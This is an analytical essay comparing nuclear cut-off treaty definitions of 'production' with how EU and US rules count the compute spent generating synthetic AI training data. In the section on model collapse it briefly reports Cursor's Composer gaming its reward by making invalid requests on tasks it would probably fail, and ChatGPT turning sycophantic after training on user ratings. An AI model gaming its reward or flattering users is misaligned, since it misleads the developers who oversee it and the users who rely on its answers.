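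The saving in inspections is smaller than the definition suggests. Podvig writes that if the treaty doesn't cover spent fuel and inspectors can't measure the plutonium entering a reprocessing plant, their confidence that nobody has diverted any will be "extremely low". They could instead check the plant's design for hidden ways to divert plutonium, but he doubts this would work at a large plant that is already running. He suggests extending checks to the spent fuel arriving at the plant, and preferably to fuel in storage at the reactors. Some monitoring of spent fuel would be necessary under all four definitions, since a state could otherwise send it to a secret plant.

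The same is true of uranium. A treaty that covered only uranium enriched above 90% would still need inspectors at plants enriching to 5%, to check that nobody was enriching the uranium further. Podvig judges that the inspections needed from the uranium mine to the enrichment plant would be the same under every definition. A narrow definition mainly reduces how much material inspectors have to follow after production.

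Cost is a weak argument for leaving spent fuel out. IPFM calculates that even an extra $100 million a year for safeguards, nearly as much as the IAEA spent on them in 2007, would equal 0.004 cents per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, about a thousandth of the cost of generating it. The objection that inspections might reveal military secrets is more serious, but it applies much less to a storage pond for civilian fuel than to a former weapons plant.

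The narrow definition's bigger weakness is that it ignores how quickly a state could separate plutonium if it left the treaty. Suppose a country has 1,000 tonnes of old spent fuel and a civilian reprocessing plant as large as Rokkasho. At 1% plutonium, the fuel contains 10 tonnes, or 1,250 significant quantities, none of which counts as "produced" under that definition. The 2006 American draft would let the country withdraw with three months' notice. In the three months after that, the plant could separate 2 tonnes of this plutonium, enough for about 250 bombs by the IAEA's planning figure. Recording the spent fuel would not prevent this, but other governments would know how much plutonium was available.

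How much another 8 kg of plutonium matters depends on how much the country already has. In *Addressing Disparities in a Non-Discriminatory Fissile Material Treaty*, Podvig, Shea and Fedchenko (2017) give estimates of separated plutonium outside safeguards. Russia had 180 tonnes, so another 8 kg would make almost no difference to its military strength. Pakistan had about 200 kg, so 8 kg would be a 4% increase. North Korea had about 30 kg, so 8 kg would be an increase of more than a quarter.

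For this reason, some experts would accept less sensitive inspections in nuclear-armed states. They borrow the arms control test that verification is good enough if it reveals a militarily important violation in time for others to respond. But a looser standard would suit Russia much better than Pakistan. It would also weaken the claim that the treaty treats all states equally, which is one of the treaty's main attractions for those that have complained about the NPT. Podvig and colleagues add that a modern weapon probably needs only 3 to 4 kg of plutonium. If the aim were to detect enough plutonium for one such weapon, inspections would have to be stricter in nuclear-armed states than elsewhere.

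### The words "for nuclear weapons"

Even separation would usually remain legal under a cut-off treaty. All three drafts ban production only "for" nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. The French text explicitly preserves the right to produce fissile material for civilian use. IPFM explains that its draft must allow for states that recycle plutonium as reactor fuel or make highly enriched uranium for submarines. A treaty banning all separation would be simpler to enforce, but France and Japan would have to end their reprocessing programmes to join it.

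Inspectors can't tell what plutonium will be used for when the plant separates it. The chemistry is the same whether the powder will go into MOX fuel or a warhead, and a government can change its mind years later. The American and French drafts therefore also ban using any newly produced material in weapons. Checking compliance with that ban means tracking where the plutonium goes for as long as it remains usable, instead of judging a government's intentions.

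The French and IPFM drafts provide for such tracking, but the American draft has no inspections. Under it, a government that suspected a violation could use its own intelligence, consult the other members or go to the UN Security Council. In a separate paper for the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that is supposed to negotiate the treaty, the United States described its definitions as suitable for a treaty without verification. That qualification matters because a ban on production for a particular purpose depends more on verification than a total ban would. Under a total ban, evidence that a reprocessing plant was running would be enough to prove a violation.

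The purpose of production is especially hard to check when the material also has military uses other than explosives. Naval reactors use an estimated 3,200 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, according to Podvig, and a state could keep producing it for them. Inspectors would have to confirm that none went into warheads without learning how the submarines work, and nobody has yet developed procedures for doing so. IPFM's draft would even allow the production of highly enriched uranium to fuel reactors that make tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads, because the uranium itself would never be part of a bomb.

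Governments have also changed the declared purpose of material. The United States withdrew 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from IAEA safeguards and moved it to a reserve for naval fuel, as its voluntary agreement allowed. Schaper would rule this out with a one-way principle: "Once civilian, forever civilian; once under safeguards, forever under safeguards." This would make purpose easier to verify, since inspectors would only have to show that civilian material had stayed in civilian use.

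A ban on production also misses material that a state obtains from someone else. Podvig (2024), in *Taking stock of the fissile material cut-off treaty process*, argues that a ban needs a strategy for transfers between nuclear-armed states. The concern is realistic, since Britain has shipped plutonium to the United States. IPFM's draft bans acquiring or transferring fissile material for weapons, whereas the basic obligation in the American draft mentions only production and use.

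### Where the negotiations stand

The UN General Assembly called for a fissile material cut-off treaty in 1993, and in 1995 the Conference on Disarmament accepted a mandate to negotiate one. The conference has 65 members and works by consensus. It negotiated for only a couple of weeks, in August 1998, without result, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Unveils Draft Fissile Material Treaty*. In December 2023 the General Assembly again urged the conference to begin negotiations. In September 2024 twelve countries, including the United States, Britain, France and Japan, formed a group to build support for talks. Pakistan was still blocking them as of November 2024, when the Arms Control Association's *Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) at a Glance* was last reviewed.

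Pakistan objects that a ban on future production alone would lock in India's larger stock, and it wants the treaty to cover existing material too. The size of India's lead depends partly on which plutonium counts. By the 2017 estimates, India had 5.7 tonnes of unsafeguarded separated plutonium, about 28 times Pakistan's 0.2 tonnes. But about 5 tonnes of that came from power-reactor fuel. If only weapon-grade plutonium counts, and all 5 tonnes are below that grade, the ratio falls to between three and four to one. This gives Pakistan a reason to insist that reactor-grade plutonium is bomb material, and India a reason to resist.

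Most nuclear-weapon states want to leave existing stocks out of the treaty. They argue that a limit on growth is worth having by itself and that including old material would make agreement harder. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have all declared an end to production for weapons, so a ban on future production would change little for them. States without nuclear weapons worry that such a treaty would leave them with no influence over the material already in weapons programmes. As a compromise, Podvig suggests that the treaty ban only new production but set up a system to verify the disposal of any old material a government chose to give up. This seems sensible, because inspectors would need much the same system for newly produced civilian material anyway. But it doesn't answer Pakistan's objection, because India could keep all of its existing stock.

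### Recording, controlling and banning

Three separate legal acts underlie the two meanings of "production". A state can record plutonium when it forms in a reactor, control it when someone separates it, and ban its production or use for a particular purpose. The 5 kg of plutonium in a spent fuel assembly might be subject to all three. The operator enters it in the accounts as nuclear production. If the fuel came from the United States, the owner needs American consent to reprocess it. A cut-off treaty would then permit separating the plutonium for reactor fuel but forbid separating it for a bomb.

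Governments can adopt any of these measures without the others. INFCIRC/153 requires a record of reactor plutonium but doesn't forbid separating it. American consent rights restrict reprocessing even when everyone accepts that the purpose is peaceful. The 2006 American draft would ban production for weapons without creating a register or sending inspectors, although such a ban is hard to enforce.

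Recording plutonium from a power reactor as "production" in nuclear material accounts has never made running the reactor an offence, or even an activity that needs the IAEA's permission. An AI treaty could likewise require developers to record synthetic data without classifying the inference that generated it as training. Separate rules could cover which activities need permission and which purposes are forbidden.

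## How inference makes training data

A register of synthetic data would have to cover several kinds of computation. Developers run models to rewrite web pages, to attempt the same problem many times and to produce training data for smaller models. They also collect data from customers' use of their products. They may train on the outputs seconds later on neighbouring chips or years later in another country.

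### The cost of writing a token and learning from it

A dense model uses every parameter for every token, with one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A model with $P$ parameters therefore needs about $2P$ FLOP to generate a token. Training on a token starts with the same calculation, then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. This second step takes about $4P$ FLOP, bringing the total for training to about $6P$. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses these standard approximations to compare the compute needed to make data with the compute needed to train on it.

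Suppose a model with $P_w$ parameters writes the data, the developer keeps a fraction $k$ of it, and a model with $P_l$ parameters trains once on what remains. Then

$$\frac{\text{generation}}{\text{training}} \approx \frac{2P_w}{6P_l\,k}$$

If the same model generates the data and trains on it, and the developer keeps every sample, generation takes a third as much compute as training. If the developer keeps one sample in ten, the model has to generate ten tokens for each one it trains on. Generating those ten tokens takes $20P$ FLOP and training on the one kept takes $6P$, so generation takes about 3.3 times as much compute as training.

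A larger writer raises the ratio further. In the hypothetical case from the background section, a model of $10^{12}$ parameters wrote $10^{13}$ tokens, and a model of $10^{11}$ parameters trained on the best tenth of them. With the factors of 2 and 6 that Forethought's formula leaves out, generation takes $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and training takes $6 \times 10^{23}$, a ratio of 33. The formula also leaves out the compute the writer uses to read the prompt, another $2P_w$ FLOP per token, which matters when the prompt is a long document.

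### Writing documents for pre-training

The computing power available for training has grown much faster than the supply of good human text. One remedy is to have a model rewrite existing text. The developer gives the model a web page and asks for a new version, such as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. The developer then mixes the new versions with human text and pre-trains a new model on the mixture.

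Roberts and colleagues measured how much of the mixture should be rewritten text. They trained small models on eleven mixtures and used the results to predict that 32% would be best for a budget of $10^{22}$ FLOP, including the compute used for rewriting. They then tried four mixtures at that budget, and the one with 32% did best on general web text. For mathematics and code, the best share of rewritten text reached 100% at much smaller budgets, probably because the rewriting model had learnt from better mathematics and code than the web pages contained.

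The rewriter had 1.7 billion parameters and the final model 22 billion, so by the arithmetic above, reading and rewriting took less than 2% of the compute budget. A weaker model can also help make a stronger one. The final model predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, although the rewriter had been trained with about ten times as much compute.

In a second experiment, Roberts and colleagues limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of human text. A model trained on that text rewrote it, and new models of the same size trained on a mixture of originals and rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new models did better than the best model trained on the originals alone. The experiment used no new human text or stronger model, so a shortage of human text limits training less than it might seem to.

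*It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company Pleias, uses no human text in the training run. The pipeline starts with 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model writes questions about each passage, and another writes answers with the reasoning behind them, producing almost 80 billion tokens. A model with 600 million parameters trained on this text averaged 42% on 22 multiple-choice tests. Two otherwise identical models were trained on Wikipedia itself or on educational documents, and then on a set of conversations. They scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing. The synthetic text already presented the facts as questions and answers, a step that is left to a later stage when a model trains on ordinary articles.

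### Keeping the answers that pass a check

When a developer trains a model on checked attempts at mathematics or programming problems, the check may compare an answer with a known one or run a set of tests on a program.

If each attempt has a chance $p$ of being right, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and a 99% chance in 44. Harder problems take more compute per correct solution. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and the same model trains on the successes, generating the data takes about 33 times as much compute as training on it.

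DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used this method for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. It sampled many answers from a partly trained version of the model and kept about 600,000 examples of correct, readable reasoning. It then added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. DeepSeek trained its base model on all 800,000 examples, then did a final round of reinforcement learning.

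Forethought suggests a looser version for work that isn't simply right or wrong. A model could write many essays, edit them over several rounds and grade them for originality and errors, and the developer would keep only the best. The developer could also use the same grading to remove poor human documents from the training data. Inference would then improve the dataset without adding any text to it, and a register of model outputs would miss that contribution.

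### Reinforcement-learning rollouts

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model generates data and trains on it in a loop. In each round, the current model makes several attempts (rollouts) at each task in a batch. A program checks the results, or a separate reward model scores them where no exact check exists. Training software then adjusts the model's parameters, and the updated model starts on the next batch. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to make this loop more efficient.

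In a common method called group relative policy optimisation, an attempt's score depends on how it compares with the other attempts at the same task:

$$A = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r$ is the attempt's reward, $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two of eight attempts are right and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes answers like the right ones more likely and those like the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

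Failed attempts are part of the training data in RL, whereas a developer who trains only on answers that passed a check throws them away. RL developers usually discard all the rollouts after each update, because the next update needs new ones from the changed model.

Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, tested whether the discarded rollouts could be used to reproduce the result of an RL run. They saved every batch from runs of 1,000 steps, then trained the starting model again on the saved rollouts. Repeating the original updates failed because small differences from the original run grew until the model's performance collapsed. Training the model to imitate the rollouts worked, even though it received no rewards and the rollouts included both right and wrong answers.

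Training on a few of the rollouts was often enough to bring the starting model close to the finished one. A model with 1.7 billion parameters came within one percentage point of its finished version on tests of mathematics and logic after repeated training on only the last batch, which was 0.1% of the total. Before this training, the gap on one set of logic puzzles was 72 points. A smaller model learning school mathematics needed the last 50 batches to get equally close. All the models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the shortcut may work less well for the largest ones.

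If it does carry over, a small file could transfer much of the benefit of an expensive RL run. The last batch in the mathematics run held 4,096 rollouts. Such a file resembles separated plutonium more than spent fuel, because its holder can skip most of the expensive work.

### Distillation from a stronger model

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually stronger. The developer gives the teacher prompts or ordinary text, and the teacher generates either answers or a probability for each possible next token. Training then adjusts the student's parameters so that its outputs more closely match the teacher's. The probabilities contain more information than the text because they also show how likely the alternative tokens were.

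Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. The research organisation Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took only 3% as much compute to train. In 2025 Meta distilled the smaller models in its Llama 4 family from a larger one called Behemoth.

DeepSeek distilled R1 by reusing the 800,000 examples it had already collected. It trained six smaller models on them, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, starting from open models made by Alibaba and Meta. The company had paid for the inference once and used the output for seven models, including R1 itself. (Developers can also distil a competitor's model, with or without permission.)

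The student's training run gives little information about what made the student capable. Its abilities depend on the teacher's training, the inference that produced the teacher's outputs, and the $6P$ FLOP per token used to train the student on those outputs.

### Repeated amplification and distillation

A model can also produce its own training data if it has extra computation. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote Forethought's essay, illustrates this with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind described in 2017.

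AlphaGo Zero's model took a board position and estimated which moves a skilled player might choose and who would win. In the amplification step, a search program called the model thousands of times to explore moves and countermoves, which made play much stronger but took far more computation. The amplified player played 25,000 games against itself, and the developers kept the positions, the moves the search program ranked highest and the results. In the distillation step, they trained the model to predict those moves and results directly. The improved model then guided the search in the next round.

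Within 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero could beat, by 100 games to none, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, the best humans score in the low 3,000s. The final program scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, so the model had learned to play at a professional level without looking ahead.

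Go suits this method because the rules always determine who has won. In early 2025, Ord thought language models might improve in the same way, by learning to give directly the answers they had previously reached through long reasoning. He was unsure how far this would go, since progress might soon level off or each round might need a bigger model. That October, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cited reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of its reasoning model o1 to generate training data for the next one, o3. Reinforcement learning with checked answers works similarly, but in much smaller steps. The model makes several attempts, some of them better than its average, and the update raises that average.

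### Data left over from serving users

The methods above all generate data deliberately. By-product data costs a company nothing extra to generate, because customers asked for the outputs anyway. Customers' reactions also help show whether an answer was useful.

Coding tools provide the best-documented cases. The company Cursor makes a program for writing code, and its Tab feature suggests the programmer's next change. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how the company trains on users' reactions. The model sees the programmer's code and offers a suggestion, and the software records whether the programmer accepts it. In a simplified version of the scoring, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

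$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Cursor's Tab model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor could release a new version and collect the next batch of data within two hours. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

By March 2026 Cursor was doing the same with Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, updates the model's parameters and tests the new version before releasing it. In a trial with users, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

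Copilot, the coding assistant from Microsoft-owned GitHub, is a similar source of data. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April the company would train on the inputs and outputs of individual users unless they opted out. Business customers are exempt. The data can include suggestions that users accepted or modified, the surrounding code and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft employees and reported that users accepted more suggestions as a result.

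General chatbots produce by-product data as well. OpenAI used ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward signal in an update of April 2025.

The line between by-product and deliberate data is not always clear. GitHub's data is entirely a by-product, because Copilot has to process the same code for a user who has opted out. Cursor's customers would also have asked for help anyway, but the company releases new versions several times a day partly because its training method needs data from the current model. The same computation serves a customer and makes a rollout, and the computation does not show which purpose mattered more.

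### Why developers can't recycle everything

If training on model outputs always helped, a developer could feed a model its own text indefinitely. In practice the text gets narrower. Suppose one document in every 1,000 in a human library concerns a rare disease, and a model that has learnt this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

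A successor trained only on those documents would have no information about the disease, and neither would any model trained on the successor's output. Unusual phrasings and opinions disappear in the same way, while errors can pass from one generation to the next. Researchers call this model collapse. *It's All Training* cites Shumailov and others, who found that repeated training on model outputs reduces their diversity.

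Collapse depends on replacing the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that the damage stays limited if developers keep the human text and add synthetic text to it. In the library example, every new model could still learn from the original document about the disease. The mixtures that Roberts and colleagues tested also keep human text, and each rewrite starts from a human document. Pleias's training text contains no human documents, but its pipeline ties each factual question to a Wikipedia passage and varies the type of question, its difficulty and the imagined reader.

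Starting from real documents prevents collapse but doesn't extend a model's knowledge much beyond them. Pleias tested its largest model on people and subjects outside its source articles. The model declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 20% for subjects in the articles. When it did answer, 62% of its checkable claims were correct, down from 82%.

Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that removing bad outputs can also prevent collapse, even with an imperfect checker. But the checker has to be very accurate when correct answers are rare. If a model solves 1% of a set of hard problems and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the failures, about half of the answers that pass are wrong.

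A model can also learn to exploit a weak check during training. Cursor's engineers at first discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid request to another program. Composer learnt to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, so that it avoided the negative reward. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. User ratings have their own bias. OpenAI thought the thumbs-up data used in its April 2025 update, along with other changes, might have helped make ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too eager to please.

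Sheng and colleagues successfully trained a student on unfiltered rollouts, but selection had taken place before the rollouts were saved, because the model that wrote the last batch had already been through nearly 1,000 rounds of reward. The quality of the data depended on how good the model was when it wrote them. When Sheng and colleagues replayed the batches in reverse order, the student's score on a mathematics test rose from 57% to 70%, then fell back to 57% as it reached the early batches.

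### How much computation goes into the data

Published measurements of the share of computation that goes into generating data vary widely, partly because they compare different things.

| Case | What generated the data | Share |
|---|---|---|
| phi-4, a small Microsoft model (Epoch AI) | GPT-4o writing training text | About 25% of pre-training compute |
| 600-million-parameter model (*It's All Training*) | Several models writing questions and answers | 65% of chip-hours |
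| RL for reasoning models (Gholipour and colleagues) | Rollouts | 49% to over 90% of the time per step |

The phi-4 figure is from 2024, and Epoch AI considered it relatively extreme for its time. The share in *It's All Training* is higher because large models wrote text to train a small one. The model that wrote the questions had 12 billion parameters, 20 times as many as the small model. Across the whole project, including failed experiments, generation took 10,804 chip-hours and training took 4,936. Those totals exclude more than 81,000 requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose answers were used to teach the writing models their tasks.

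The 65% also depends on Pleias's choice to divide the cost of the final dataset equally among the four models it trained. If the whole cost were assigned to one model, generation would be 88% of that model's total. The share falls each time someone trains another model on the published data.

Rewriting's share of the total cost can also fall as the student model grows. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), another rewriting pipeline took 26.7% of the total cost for a model of 400 million parameters and 19.2% for one of 1.1 billion.

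Rollouts' share of training compute depends on whether it is measured in FLOP or chip-hours. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate each token, another to compare it with a reference model, and the usual training computation. For a dense model with $P$ parameters, that is $2P + 2P + 6P = 10P$ FLOP per token, so rollouts account for a fifth of the total. But *SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollouts can take 70% of the computing resources when answers run to 16,000 tokens. Chips generate text one token at a time and spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory, so they perform far fewer operations per second than they could. They also wait for the longest answers to finish. An inspector who counted FLOP might therefore treat rollouts as a minor part of the job even when they took most of the chip-hours.

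Reinforcement learning (RL) as a whole has grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, used about a fifth as much compute for RL as its base model had used for pre-training. R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. According to reports that Ord cites, by July 2025 the American company xAI was using roughly as much compute for RL as for pre-training in its model Grok 4.

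Figures for whole companies are much less precise. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the training runs behind released models took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. It puts the share at 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers, over roughly the following year. The remaining 77% to 90% includes synthetic data, experiments and models that were never released, but the companies don't publish a breakdown.

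## How laws and draft treaties count the compute behind synthetic data

Generating a dataset can take several times as much computation as training a model on it. Which models a compute threshold covers therefore depends heavily on whether lawmakers count that computation. The European Union counts it for most private synthetic data. American definitions don't mention synthetic data, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues seems to count the computation only when a model generates the data during reinforcement learning.

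### What the European Union counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP. Such a model is still legal, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer may argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission may designate a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk. A counting mistake therefore has less serious consequences than it would under a ban.

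According to Recital 111, part of the act's explanatory preamble, the "cumulative" total covers compute used for any activity or method that is meant to make the model more capable "prior to deployment". The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but create no duties by themselves.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define "training compute" in two ways. For deciding whether a model is general-purpose, where the usual threshold is $10^{23}$ FLOP, it means only the computation that directly contributes to updating parameters. For deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, the developer must as a general rule count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Inference used to generate a private dataset therefore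 counts toward the systemic-risk threshold but not toward the general-purpose one.

Paragraphs 119 to 122 of the guidelines sort the main cases as follows:

| Computation | Counts towards $10^{25}$ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the new model reuses or merges | Yes |
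| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests that don't improve the model | No |
| Failed experiments in data generation whose results the developer discards | No |

The European Commission counts the compute used to generate discarded samples. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all 100 to find the 10. The same reasoning applies to failed rollouts in reinforcement learning, even those that contribute nothing to an update.

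The boundary between a discarded sample and a failed experiment is unclear. Suppose a developer generates ten equally large batches of text with different prompts and finds only one useful. The developer leaves out the compute for the other nine if they were failed experiments, but includes it if they were candidates in a selection, which makes the count ten times as high. The computation is the same either way, and the developer writes the records that would show which description is right.

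The rule also treats training on a model's outputs very differently from starting with its parameters. Suppose a teacher model with $10^{12}$ parameters took $10^{26}$ FLOP to train and now generates $10^{12}$ tokens for a student. Generating the text takes $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which counts if the text is private. The teacher's own training does not count, but all $10^{26}$ FLOP would count if the developer started the new model from the teacher's parameters. This makes some sense, because a copy starts with everything the teacher learnt and a student may pick up only part of it. Still, a strong student can stay below the threshold even though it depends on a training run that used ten times that much compute.

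The European Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. That reason applies poorly to a developer that generated the data itself. On a literal reading, a company could publish a dataset, train on it and leave out the compute used to make it. Having to share the data with competitors should discourage most companies from doing this.

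### One model on both sides of the line

Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters trains once on 1.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text. A model of the same size wrote the text, and the developer kept one token in ten. With the usual approximations of 6 FLOP per parameter to train on a token and 2 to generate one, the totals are:

$$\text{training} = 6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{12}) = 3.6 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

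$$\text{generation} = 2 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Training and data generation together come to $1.56 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The model exceeds the EU's threshold only because the compute used for generation counts. If the developer publishes the dataset, the countable total for the same model falls to $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about a third of the threshold.

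Whether the total crosses the threshold depends on how selective the developer is. Keeping one token in five would bring it to $9.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just under the threshold, and keeping one in six would bring it to $1.08 \times 10^{25}$, just over. It is reasonable for the rule to work this way if stricter selection makes the model more capable. The total also depends on the size of the writing model. One with 40 billion parameters would use only $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to write the same 15 trillion tokens, and the total would be less than half the threshold.

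The European Commission accepts a compute estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, the true figure is within 30% of the reported number. A model reported at $1.56 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would be above the $10^{25}$ threshold even if the true figure were 30% lower, but a model reported at $9.6 \times 10^{24}$ could have used $1.25 \times 10^{25}$. This margin is tolerable for a threshold that serves as a filter. It would be useless for enforcing the ban that Scher and colleagues propose, because 30% of the Commission's threshold is $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, three times the size of the largest training run they would allow.

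A developer may estimate compute from the model's design, as above, or from the use of its chips:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the time in seconds, $H$ each chip's peak speed and $U$ the share of that speed the chips achieve. Ten thousand H100 chips training for 30 days at 50% of their peak perform about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The same chips generating text for 30 days at 10% of their peak perform about $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The developer pays the same for the chips either way, but generating text uses a fifth as much of the legal allowance.

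### Answers that customers asked for

The EU's rule is hardest to apply to by-product data. Paragraph 120 of the guidelines covers any private synthetic data on which a model trains, which seems to include answers to customers' questions once a developer trains on them. Recital 111, however, refers to activities *intended* to enhance a model's capabilities. A company that answers a question about tax law intends to serve the customer, and may decide only years later to train on the answer.

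Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes $10^{13}$ tokens for customers in a year, which takes $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The developer searches all the conversations and trains the next model on the best 1%. Three totals are possible for the generation of that data:

- If the original purpose decides, the developer adds nothing.
- If only the answers used for training count, it adds $8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.
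- If the rejected answers count as discarded samples, it adds the full $8 \times 10^{24}$, which is 80% of the threshold.

The last total follows the words of paragraph 120 most closely, but it would make a model more likely to be classified as posing "systemic risk" just because its predecessor was popular. The predecessor's customers would have received its answers even if the developer had never trained on them. The purpose test could count too little compute, because a developer could offer a free service mainly to collect training data and describe all of the inference as customer service. Cursor already uses the same computation to serve programmers and collect training data.

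Counting only the compute used to generate answers that enter training seems the best compromise. This rule doesn't depend on anybody's intentions, and it leaves out inference that never affected the new model. Neither the recital nor the guidelines clearly adopts it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the act means.

The recital's phrase "prior to deployment" probably doesn't exclude customer data, because the model that will be trained on that data may not have been deployed yet, even though the model that answered the customers' questions has. The phrase is harder to apply when a company keeps updating a single product, because someone has to decide whether each version is a new model.

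Under any of these readings, the computation counts toward the total only when someone trains on its output. A state must report the plutonium that forms in a reactor whether or not anyone plans to separate it, but the EU's compute rule has no similar requirement for stored model outputs. A developer that kept the text but not the records of how it was made would have to work out later how much compute it took.

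### Whether the rule changed in 2026

The counting rule seems to have survived last summer's amendments to the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms that legislators amended the law that year. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, but lists no amendment to the compute threshold or to what counts towards it.

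The European Commission's publication page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the date as 18 July 2025. The same Mayer Brown update gives two dates in 2026. These are probably mistakes rather than signs of a new edition, because the update describes the same $10^{23}$ FLOP criterion as the 2025 text.

Enforcement changed on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three weeks later, its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A developer that leaves the generation of private data out of its compute count now risks a penalty, although it could still dispute the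 Commission's interpretation in court.

### American definitions

President Biden's executive order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on powerful models. Until the government set a more precise test, this meant models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or more than $10^{23}$ if they were trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order didn't define which operations counted as training. A developer could reasonably have left out the compute used to generate synthetic data, since generating text doesn't train a model. A regulator could have replied that the order also required reports on "developing" and "producing" models. Nobody resolved the question before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

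California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same figure of $10^{26}$ operations but defines in more detail what counts toward it. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but the law doesn't mention synthetic data. New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it close to the Californian law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027 and also uses $10^{26}$.

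The Californian wording names reinforcement learning. A model has to generate rollouts before it can learn from them, so the compute for reinforcement learning naturally includes rollouts. But if a developer generates the same text in advance, stores it and uses it for pre-training, the wording gives much less reason to count the generation. Two developers could therefore generate identical text on identical chips and report different totals because one of them trained on it immediately.

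The 400-billion-parameter model is far below $10^{26}$ FLOP whether or not generation is counted, so neither state law would treat it as a frontier model. The ambiguity matters for larger models. If the ratio of generation compute to training compute stays the same, a model whose training takes between $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP would be covered only if generation counts.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 set its threshold for distilled models in dollars instead of operations. It covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. This avoided having to assign the teacher model's training compute to its students, but it required officials to know which model the developer had used as a teacher.

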